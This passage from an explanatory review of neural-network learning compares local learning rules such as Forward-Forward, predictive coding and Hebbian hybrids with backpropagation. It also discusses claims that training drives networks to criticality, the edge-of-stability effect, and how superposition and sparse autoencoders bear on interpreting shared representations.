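3. Adjust the layer's weights to push the goodness of the positive example above a threshold θ and that of the negative example below it.
4. Rescale the activations to a standard length, so that the next layer cannot simply read off the goodness, and repeat the process there.

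No gradient passes between layers. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss of a layer as

−log σ(G₊ − θ) − log σ(θ − G₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and G₊ and G₋ are the goodness of the positive and the negative example. For units that turn negative sums into zero, differentiating this gives a familiar rule:

Δwᵢⱼ = 2η (1 − σ(G₊ − θ)) aᵢaⱼ for a positive example

Δwᵢⱼ = −2η σ(G₋ − θ) aᵢaⱼ for a negative one

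This update is Hebb's rule for positive examples and its reverse for negative ones, multiplied by a factor that the whole layer shares. With a threshold of 4, a positive example that produces activations of 1 and 2 has a goodness of 5 and a factor of 0.27. A negative example that produces two activations of 1 has a factor of 0.12, because its goodness of 2 is already well below the threshold. The factor depends on all the units in the layer, so the rule is local to a layer but not to a pair of units. Someone also has to choose the negative examples.

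On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Wu and colleagues compared the methods on networks of 18 to 56 layers. Backpropagation classified 95 to 96 per cent of the test images correctly, while goodness-based versions of Forward-Forward classified 31 to 42 per cent correctly. Hinton's original Forward-Forward experiments, on shallower networks of a different design, had reached about 59 per cent.

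Other layer-by-layer methods do much better. Many of them, including some called Forward-Forward, train each layer to predict the correct class instead of separating positive from negative examples. Wu and colleagues found that such methods trailed backpropagation by 5 to 8 percentage points. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built a strong version and compared it with backpropagation on a closely matched network. It scored 91.3 per cent to backpropagation's 93.7 on CIFAR-10, and 67.3 to 73.2 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

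The gap seems to grow as the classes become harder to tell apart. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine labels and 20 coarse ones for the same images, and after a short training run Chen's method trailed by 11.4 points on the fine labels and 8.0 on the coarse. On artificial data labelled by a small random network, however, the local method drew ahead as the number of classes increased. It led by two points at fifty classes, so success on artificial tasks is a poor guide to success on photographs.

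Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, improved the local signal by making each layer's goodness reflect which features occur together as well as how strong each one is. Their method matched backpropagation on CIFAR-100, scoring 70.8 per cent against backpropagation's 70.2. It fell short on ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes of larger photographs, scoring 73.0 per cent against 87.6.

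Language modelling is harder still for local methods. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on web text, with about twenty tokens per weight. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain about the next one, so lower is better.

| Number of weights | Backpropagation | Each layer predicts the next token | Forward-Forward |
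|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward stopped improving between the two largest model sizes. Training each layer to predict the next token worked far better, but its perplexity rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times that of backpropagation as the models grew. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the trend counts against local learning more than any single figure does.

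### Why layers need to hear from later layers

One of Wu and colleagues' two explanations for the gap is that each layer's inputs keep changing, because the layers before it are learning too. Backpropagation also changes the layers together, but it does so to reduce a single loss. Forward-Forward gives each layer its own loss, so an improvement in one layer can make the next perform worse. In a toy model, the losses fell quickly and then levelled off above their minimum, at a value that depended on the number of layers.

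Their other explanation is that deeper layers lose the differences between inputs. If two images produce nearly the same activations in some layer, a goodness rule pushes the weights in nearly the same direction for both, so it does little to separate them. Backpropagation can separate them because images that need different answers produce different output errors, which travel back to the layer that merged them. The proof that the activations collapse assumes independent random weights, so it does not strictly apply to a trained network. *Increasing Width*, a study of layer-by-layer training, mentions a related problem from earlier research, that local updates tend to discard information later layers could have used.

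Wu and colleagues tested more directly how much contact between layers matters. They divided a twelve-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow within a block but not between blocks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53 per cent with one layer per block, 58 with two, 72 with four and 79 when all twelve layers formed a single block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86 per cent. Letting gradients cross layers therefore closed most of the gap, and the remaining seven points probably reflect the goodness loss itself. Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet-100, where blocks of four layers raised their accuracy from 73 to 84 per cent.

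Chen suggests that many improvements to Forward-Forward work because they partly replace the missing signal between layers. Writing the label into the input, for example, gives every layer some information about the right answer. Chen has not tested this interpretation by removing these substitutes one at a time.

Wider layers may reduce the need for a training signal from later layers. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that widening layers lets layer-by-layer training compete with backpropagation in self-supervised learning, where the targets come from the data instead of labels. Most earlier local methods that nearly matched backpropagation let gradients cross several layers.

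The usual practical argument for local learning is that it saves memory, because a layer that updates immediately does not have to store its activations for a backward pass. Jiang and colleagues measured peak memory use of 10.2 gigabytes for local learning, against 16.8 for backpropagation. But engineers can save memory under backpropagation by splitting each batch into smaller parts. When Chen allowed this on an 8-gigabyte graphics card, backpropagation needed 4.2 gigabytes and the local method 7.9, and backpropagation was slightly faster.

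### Passing the error back by settling

Predictive coding, a model from neuroscience, keeps the shared error but spreads it through interactions between neighbouring layers. Each unit has an activation and a prediction of that activation, calculated from the layer below. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared differences between the two. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained such a network by equilibrium propagation, which compares the network before and after a weak push on its output. The network does not need to settle before the push, because a single forward pass makes every activation equal its prediction and the energy zero. After a push of strength β, each hidden activation moves to a compromise between the prediction from below and the value that would best predict the layer above.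 Each weight then changes in proportion to the receiving unit's difference times the sending unit's activation, divided by β.

In the small network from the worked step, a push with β = 0.01 moves the output from 0.220 to 0.229, and the first hidden unit settles about 0.0031 above its predicted value of 0.5. Its input weight therefore grows by 0.1 × 0.0031 / 0.01, or about 0.031, almost exactly the change that backpropagation made. Each unit responds only to its neighbours, but the resulting shift in its value is approximately its backpropagated error multiplied by β.

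Kerjan and colleagues used a refined version that also pushes the output away from the target and compares the two results. They trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet set of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, a scale that neither predictive coding nor equilibrium propagation had reached. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.2 per cent of test images, compared with 12.2 per cent with backpropagation. The top prediction was wrong for 33.8 per cent of images, compared with 32.4 per cent with backpropagation.

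The network needed about as many rounds of settling as it had layers, which is the number of rounds the push takes to travel from the output to the input. Kerjan and colleagues simulated this on ordinary graphics processors and consider it unclear whether a physical device could settle efficiently.

In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) showed that with suitably scaled weights, the gradients from predictive coding approach those of backpropagation as a network becomes much wider than it is deep. They also found close agreement in wide convolutional networks and transformers. An error that starts at the output therefore still determines what every layer learns.

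### Smaller central signals

Some hybrid methods keep a central signal but reduce what it contains. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, let a local rule set the size of each change and a global signal set its direction:

Δwᵢⱼ = −η sign(∂L/∂wᵢⱼ) × |local Hebbian change|

The local part is Oja's rule with competition between the units of a layer. In the worked step, the global part would reduce to "increase" for all four weights. The idea comes from chemicals such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction in which a synapse changes.

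Adding the global sign greatly improves accuracy. On ImageNet, the purely Hebbian method SoftHebb classified 26 per cent of images correctly. With the global sign added, the same network design reached 54 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for backpropagation. On a standard fifty-layer network, the hybrid scored 73.1 per cent and backpropagation 76.0 per cent. The local part also contributes, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87 to 63 per cent in a twenty-layer network when Hua and colleagues used only the signs, with equal steps for every weight.

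This is a smaller step away from central control than it appears, because the training program still runs the complete backward pass to get the signs and then discards the sizes. Each weight also receives its own sign, whereas a chemical that spreads through brain tissue reaches many synapses at once.

Forward gradients use a much smaller signal. The training program picks a random direction in which to change all the weights, measures the slope of the loss along it, and moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the slope. In the worked example, it might pick a direction that raises both weights of the first hidden unit and lowers both weights of the second. The slope is −0.312 + 0.078 − 0.390 + 0.156 = −0.468, so the loss falls in this direction and the program moves the weights that way, although two of the four move the wrong way. These errors average out over many random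 directions, but this takes a very long time with millions of weights.

*Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) applied a version of this to a small language model. The method cut memory use by about a third, but each step took 3.2 times as long, and perplexity was 387, compared with 150 for backpropagation with the same optimiser. A better-tuned backpropagation run reached 76.

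Computers can also search for local rules. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) gave each layer a loss built from simple products of nearby quantities, then adjusted the mix of products until the layers together reduced a global loss. They tested it on a three-layer network trained to recognise digits from a single row of pixels. Rules that let each layer use values from the next one reached 67 per cent accuracy. Backpropagation reached 71 per cent, or 63 per cent with the first layer frozen at random values.

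The first layer's rule contains terms from the second layer, and Perin and colleagues think these terms may substitute for the missing backward signal. Their search also relied on backpropagation through whole training runs. The rules are local, much like an ant's foraging rule, but the search that selected them had an explicit global target.

Backpropagation may owe part of its advantage to hardware. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning methods, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found that the largest working systems still depend on gradients or something closely related. They point out that mainstream chips are best at large, synchronised batches of arithmetic and handle scattered local updates poorly. Better hardware could make local learning faster and cheaper, but it would not close the accuracy gaps that Wu and colleagues measured between models trained on the same amount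 of text.

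## Does training bring networks to a critical point?

Some physicists and neuroscientists think that neural networks also organise themselves by moving during training towards a critical point, a boundary between order and disorder, without being steered there. The evidence is mostly against this as a general claim. Being near a critical point helps some networks, but ordinary training often stops short of it or moves them away. Better evidence supports a narrower kind of self-adjustment, in which training limits the curvature of the loss.

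### Cascades and sandpiles

The simplest model of criticality is a branching process. One event, such as a unit becoming active, triggers s further events on average, and each of those triggers s more. If s is below 1, the mean size of the whole cascade is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

which is 10 when s is 0.9 and 100 when s is 0.99. Below 1 the process is subcritical and every cascade dies out. Above 1 it is supercritical and some cascades grow without limit. At exactly 1, cascades still die out but their mean size is infinite. Their sizes then follow a power law, with large cascades of size S having a probability proportional to S^(−3/2). A cascade ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, and no size is typical.

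In a deep network, the layers correspond to the generations. If each layer multiplies a weak signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after a hundred layers. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold unless the units saturate. A factor near 1 lets information from the input reach the output.

Most systems have to be tuned to reach a critical point. For a magnet, someone has to set the temperature to the particular value at which it loses its magnetism. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model sandpile that reaches its critical point without tuning. Grains land one at a time on a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Grains that cross the edge are lost. While the pile is low, avalanches are short and sand accumulates. Once it is high, avalanches often reach the edge and carry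 sand away. The pile settles into a state where, on average, one grain leaves for each one added, and avalanches come in all sizes up to the size of the grid. This is called self-organised criticality because the avalanches themselves keep the pile near its critical point.

To make the same case for neural networks, one would have to show that trained networks are at a critical point and that training brought them there.

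### Signals in untrained and trained networks

Power laws can appear in networks that have had no training. Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, sent random inputs through networks with 3,000 layers and random weights until they had collected about four million avalanches. They defined an avalanche as the stretch of layers over which a signal stayed above its starting strength. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude. But for each network width, the researchers had chosen the spread of the weights that gave the straightest line on a logarithmic plot, which is how a power law appears. According to *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the designer's choice of activation function also determines whether the exponent for avalanche size in a random network is about 3/2 or 4/3.

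The starting weights do affect learning. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained 300-layer networks from many different starting points. Training began to succeed close to where the signal was most sensitive to the spread of the starting weights, with a correlation of 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.99 on small photographs. This sensitivity predicted success better than closeness to the critical boundary. The researchers do not expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces characteristic scales. Inputs also drive a network much harder than single grains drive a sandpile.

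Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, looked at networks after training. They took 80 published image classifiers and measured how fast a small change in the input grows from layer to layer:

λ = (1/L) log Λ

Here L is the number of layers and Λ is the largest factor by which the whole network stretches a small change. Zero marks the critical point, and a positive value means that small differences grow, as they do in chaotic systems. All 80 networks were supercritical. Newer networks tended to be closer to the critical point, and networks closer to it tended to be more accurate. Measures of criticality alone accounted for 32 to 50 per cent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for measures of size.

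A simpler explanation than self-organisation for the trend over the years is that researchers kept the designs and training recipes that worked. When Vock and Meisel trained digit classifiers in the ordinary way, the networks stayed supercritical under all four weight-initialisation schemes they tried. Adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared distance of λ from zero held the networks at the critical point and improved their accuracy.

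The penalty also helped in a test where each generation of an image generator learned from the previous generation's output. Without it, the generators abruptly became subcritical after about 25 generations, and a classifier trained on their later images was 10 per cent accurate, no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy was 94.7 per cent after 40 generations when the penalty was used. These results support criticality as a design target, but the method adds central control because the training program has to measure λ for the whole network and correct it.

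### Power laws without a critical point

Small networks can come closer to criticality than large ones. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) studied LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and feed their activations back into themselves. They trained networks of 8 to 128 units to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, running each size 28 times. They counted a unit as active when its activation was unusually far from its own average. In the 8-unit networks, the estimated branching number rose during training to about 0.9, which corresponds to cascades of about ten events. Avalanche sizes in these networks followed a power law up to a cutoff, but the exponent changed considerably with the threshold for counting a unit as active.

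The larger networks remained more clearly subcritical, but most networks reached about 87 per cent accuracy regardless of size. Good performance on this task therefore did not depend on criticality. Given the trend with size, results from tiny networks may not hold for large ones.

Even the subcritical networks had slow fluctuations in activity, which researchers often take as a sign of criticality. Ren and Feng suggest that each review produces its own branching process, with its own s below 1, and that averaging over reviews creates the pattern. In a branching process, the correlation between activity now and activity t steps later is roughly sᵗ. Suppose half the reviews have s = 0.9 and half have s = 0.99. The average correlation is 0.63 after 10 steps and 0.18 after 100, whereas a single process whose correlation fell to 0.63 after 10 steps would be at 0.01 after 100. With a suitable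 spread of s values, the average follows a power law over a long range even though no single process is critical.

The same objection applies to *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025), which infers criticality during training partly from heavy-tailed gradients and from weights that come to follow a power law. Both patterns are real, but mixtures of different processes can also produce them.

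### A local rule that reaches the critical point

A network can regulate itself to criticality if its designers give it a rule for doing so. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) measured each unit's activity by how much its value varied across a batch of 32 images of digits. A unit whose value varied by more than a threshold weakened some of its incoming connections by a fixed amount, and one whose value varied by less strengthened some. At each step, half the units applied this rule and changed 1 per cent of their connections.

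The networks had nine hidden layers of 1,600 units. Some started with weights so small that signals vanished within a few layers, and others with weights so large that signals grew at every layer. After 20 passes through the images, all had reached the same state, in which activity neither grew nor shrank and λ was close to zero. The rule did not measure λ, so this is self-organisation towards criticality in a fairly strong sense.

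However, Vock and Meisel set the threshold to the average activity of the input images, so every unit adjusted itself to vary about as much as the input. The ratio of output activity to input activity, one of their two measures of criticality, therefore had to end up near 1. The fact that λ also approached zero is more informative. The updates are local, but somebody has to compute the shared threshold and supply it to every unit.

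The network learns nothing about digits from the local rule, so Vock and Meisel next alternated the rule with ordinary gradient descent in networks with 1,000 units per layer. Gradient descent alone pushed the networks steadily into the supercritical range and gave the highest accuracy. Applying the local rule more strongly kept them closer to the critical point but made them less accurate, because the two kinds of update pulled the weights in somewhat opposed directions. The earlier penalty had improved accuracy, probably because it was part of the same loss as the task, so each update was calculated from both.

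### Tuning a language model by its learning rate

*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes the boldest claim about language models. PLDR models are transformers with an unusual form of attention that uses learned power laws to build a set of internal tensors (arrays of numbers). Gokden trained ten models with 110 million weights each, nine on about 8 billion tokens and one on 41 billion. The models differed in their highest learning rate and in the length of the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises.

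Gokden's order parameter is the difference in a model's internal tensors between two rounds of text generation, divided by the tensors' average size. For the main tensor, it was between 0 and 0.02 in five models Gokden classed as near-critical, and it was 16 and 47 in two classed as subcritical. The near-critical models averaged 39.1 to 40.2 per cent on a set of standard tests, and the subcritical ones about 36 per cent. A text sample from a near-critical model was mostly readable, while one from a subcritical model was a string of unrelated words.

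Training clearly had two different outcomes, but the case for self-organised criticality is weak. A sandpile reaches its critical state from a wide range of conditions, whereas these models came near theirs only with particular learning rates and warm-ups, which Gokden chose. With a warm-up of 2,000 steps, peak learning rates of 0.0009 and 0.0012 produced near-critical models, but an intermediate peak of 0.001 led to a spike in the loss and a final order parameter of 184.

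The order parameter also measures how little the internal tensors depend on the input, which does not require a critical point. Among the four near-critical models trained on 8 billion tokens, it varied more than 2,000-fold while their average test scores differed by 0.2 points. The order parameter separates the working models from the broken ones but gives little indication of which working model is better.

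### Sudden changes during training

Other research starts with abrupt improvements during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones, then suddenly starts to generalise, sometimes much later. Physicists have compared this to a phase transition, but not all phase transitions involve a critical point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking in a two-layer network as a first-order transition, like the boiling of water. In this theory, memorising and generalising are competing stable states, and the network jumps from the first to the second when the second becomes more stable. Such a jump can be sharp without any power-law cascades.

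Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, argues that grokking involves criticality. In the main experiment, Wang trained transformers of six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 weights, to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Wang copied the gradients during training and fed them into a separate simulation modelled on earthquakes. In the simulation, each weight was a point on an artificial random graph, and points with gradients in the top tenth passed part of their value to their neighbours, which could set off more transfers.

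The largest avalanche grew with the number of weights N roughly as N^D, where D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. The largest network had 17 times as many weights as the smallest, so its largest avalanche would be about 24 times as large before grokking and 14 times as large after. In networks that never generalised, D stayed above 1. It began to differ between these networks and the ones that did generalise 100 to 200 passes through the data before the latter's test accuracy improved.

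These avalanches happen in Wang's simulation, not in the network. Unstructured random gradients also give a value of 1, so Wang relies on the value crossing 1 at the moment of grokking. In a second task the value crossed 1 in the opposite direction, but that task has only four possible inputs, all used in training, so it cannot show delayed generalisation. The measure may well be a useful early warning of grokking in small networks, but a change in how gradients are correlated could explain the crossing without a critical point.

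To look for a transition in ordinary text, Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights on the works of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and repeated the run with five random starting points. The loss fell smoothly, but around 230 to 250 passes through the data, the generated words changed quickly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply.

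Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the output. If a model's chance of getting each letter right rises smoothly from 50 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting a five-letter word right rises from 3 to 59 per cent. Hong and Hong tried to avoid this problem by tracking several continuous statistics, but they counted a word as correct only if it matched the vocabulary exactly. They also generally had the model output its most probable character, which can change abruptly when two probabilities cross. Because they tested only one size of model, they could not check whether the change becomes sharper in larger models, as a phase transition should. Other jumps, such as those that occur when modules form, have a visible cause inside the network.

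### The edge of stability

Training does adjust itself to a boundary in one well-documented case, although the boundary concerns the learning process and not the signals in the network. For a loss shaped like a bowl with curvature c, L = ½cx², gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

The steps converge on the bottom only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature c must be below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5 and the oscillation dies away. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and the oscillation grows.

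A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these is its sharpness. In full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples, sharpness often rises to a limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers around it. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small image transformer trained at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Sharpness reached the limit after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose, but then sharpness dropped below the limit and the oscillations shrank. This cycle repeated, and the loss still fell overall.

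The swings themselves bring the sharpness down, without any component measuring it or comparing it with a limit. The loss surface is like a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. At a distance x from the valley floor, the walls add ½cx² to the loss, where c is the curvature across the valley. Because c is smaller towards the wide end, moving downhill partly means moving that way. This push is stronger when the swings are larger and fades as they die away.

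Earlier work had explained the cycle when only one direction is unstable. Usually several are, and their interactions can be chaotic. Cohen and colleagues avoid following each swing and describe the average path, which they call the central flow. With one unstable direction it is

dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness S, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. To find σ², they ask how large the swings must be for their push to cancel the natural rise in sharpness exactly. The resulting equations predicted the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss for several kinds of network. Along the central flow the loss never rises, so the bumps in the real loss curve come from the swings.

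Engineers set the learning rate here as well, and this fixes the limit, but training itself brings the sharpness to that limit and keeps it there. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the speed of the flow and lowers the limit from 200 to 100. As in the sandpile, a slow build-up triggers a fast release, but the feedback does not require releases of all sizes, so it is not evidence of self-organised criticality.

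Cohen and colleagues derived their equations informally, and their predictions become less accurate at high learning rates or when the loss has large spikes. They tested full-batch training on fairly small networks, whereas developers of large models use a fresh sample of examples at each step. Other researchers have seen similar behaviour with this kind of sampling, but the central flow does not yet cover that case. Nobody has explained why sharpness tends to rise during training.

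## How can many units share the storage of one idea?

Each training step slightly changes many weights, so what a network learns from one example is spread over many connections. When it runs, the network usually represents an idea such as "chimpanzee" as a pattern of activation across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Sharing units lets a network represent more things than it has units and apply what it learns about one thing to similar things, but it also makes single units hard to interpret.

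### One unit per item or one pattern per item

The simplest way to represent a set of items is to give each its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern across many units and each unit helps represent many items. A local representation is easy to read but uses units inefficiently. With n on/off units, it can represent only n items, while a distributed representation can represent up to 2ⁿ. For thirty units, that is 30 items compared with about a billion.

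If every possible pattern stood for an item, one wrong unit would turn one item into another. Showing two items at once is also hard. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. A network that distinguishes 10 sizes, 10 colours and 100 makes of car needs 10,000 units if each combination has its own unit, but only 120 if each property does. With only 120 units, a big yellow Volkswagen next to a small red Fiat activates the same six units as a small yellow Volkswagen next to a big red Fiat. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. For sentences, they suggest a separate group of units for each role, so that in "chimpanzees like onions" one group holds the pattern for chimpanzees and another the pattern for onions.

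In a distributed scheme, similar items share what the network learns about any of them. Suppose a network represents chimpanzees with two units common to all apes and one unit of their own, and gorillas with the same two ape units and a different third unit. An output unit for "likes onions" adds up its weighted inputs, and its weights start at zero. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights from the three active units rise to one third each. The output is then 1 for chimpanzees and two thirds for gorillas, although no training example involved gorillas.

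If the network then learns that gibbons and orang-utans do not like onions, the weights from the ape units fall. Once the network has been trained repeatedly and gets all three facts right, its output for gorillas is about 0.29, and most of what it has learned about chimpanzees is stored in the weight from their own unit, which is 0.71. If each ape had been represented only by its own unit, the output for gorillas would have stayed at zero throughout. When the items are unrelated, the same spillover is harmful and is called interference.

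A distributed scheme can also store a new idea without adding a unit, by using a new pattern of activity and making small changes to many weights. A local scheme would have to find a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

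Units that each respond to a wide range of inputs can even be more precise together than narrowly tuned ones. Hinton and colleagues imagined units that mark the position of a dot, each responding anywhere within its own circular zone. As the dot moves, the pattern changes whenever it enters or leaves a zone, and larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges. For items that vary in k dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to

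n rᵏ⁻¹

where n is the number of units and r the radius of their zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This works only if few dots are present at once, because otherwise each zone contains several and the pattern no longer separates them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Modern networks have graded activations, and a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, an arrow of length 1, the activations are

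h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

To read a feature back, a later unit can multiply h by wᵢ, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives exactly fᵢ if all the directions are at right angles, but a space can have only as many such directions as it has dimensions. Storing more features than that is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which three features share two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's readout is its own full value minus half the value of each of the other two.

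| Strengths of the three features | Readouts | With negatives cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, setting negative readouts to zero recovers it exactly, and ordinary units already do this. When two are equally active, the readouts identify both, but at only half their strength. A weak feature can disappear when a strong one is also active. Three equally active features cancel out completely, so no readout could distinguish them from an input with no active features.

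Sharing two units among three features works better than giving two features a unit each and dropping the third, provided the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the others. Dropping one feature then gives an average squared error of p. Sharing gives a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. This is smaller than p when p is below about 0.46. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and dropping a feature gives 0.01, or 66 times as much. At p = 0.5, sharing gives 0.56 and dropping gives 0.5.

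Networks can learn such arrangements without instructions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reproduce them. According to Shi and colleagues, the networks gave some features a dimension of their own, dropped others, and packed the rest into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other shapes. How a network treated a feature depended on how rare and how important the feature was. Nobody designed these shapes, since the loss measured only how accurately the networks reproduced the features.

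Large networks have much more room for features that overlap only slightly. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so in 1,000 dimensions a typical overlap is about 0.03. Ten other active features then disturb a readout by about 0.1, which is small next to a signal of 1, but a thousand would disturb it by about 1. The same kind of noise limits the number of patterns a Hopfield network can store. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accordingly describes networks that have far more features than neurons, but in which the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of neurons.

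The number of features that can be active at once also depends on the method used to read them. Shi and colleagues report that if a single set of weighted sums must work for every combination of features, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly as the square of the number of active features. Searching for the combination with the fewest active features needs a number of dimensions that grows only roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A network's layers work more like the weighted sums, so the network may be unable to use everything its activations contain.

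### Units with several meanings

In the three-feature example, the first unit has an activation of 1 for one feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so its value alone cannot distinguish those two. Units in large models can respond to a much wider mix of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit that might respond to city names, date formats and pieces of program code. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that units with a single meaning can exist in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the most important or frequent features get their own units.

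Superposition is a good explanation for mixed units, but they can also occur without it. Suppose two features each have their own unit. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Mixed units can also arise from random starting weights, even in a network with enough units to give each feature its own.

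People are also quick to see meanings that may not be there. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment with the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that gave a unit its highest values. They found one 80 per cent of the time for units, 82 per cent for random directions, which had no special role in the model, and 14 per cent for random sets of sentences.

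The evidence from large models is mostly indirect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), about a 2024 project on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from toy networks that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

One of the few quantitative tests, from 2025, is based on how much features overlap. If the resulting interference causes a model's errors, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the number of dimensions m grows. In open language models, it fell in proportion to about 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. But the analysis counted every token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked only at the final weights, which turn activations into predictions. Shi and colleagues point out that it did not measure the intermediate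 layers, and that a matching exponent does not show that interference is the cause.

### Sparse dictionaries

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second, wider network on the activations of the first. The most common type is the sparse autoencoder:

z = f(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is a vector of activations and ĥ its reconstruction, f turns negative values into zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. Each entry of z is a latent, a candidate for a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training reduces

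|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

where λ sets the price of activity. The dictionary has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most latents at zero. This relies on the rarity that makes superposition worthwhile in the first place.

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 33.5 million latents, some of which responded to deception, security holes in code or flattery. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations of one middle layer. Researchers used a related kind of dictionary to trace the computation of an 18-layer model. Weighted by strength, 39 per cent of the input's influence on the output still passed through what the dictionary left unexplained.

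It is also uncertain whether the latents are the model's own features. In a 2026 comparison, researchers froze part of a dictionary at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting values, and trained the rest. Short descriptions predicted when the latents were active almost as well for these dictionaries (a score of 0.87) as for fully trained ones (0.90). On a test of editing facts, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So the usual scores are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. The fully trained dictionary did clearly better on a more demanding test, which examined how a model works out which person in a sentence received something.

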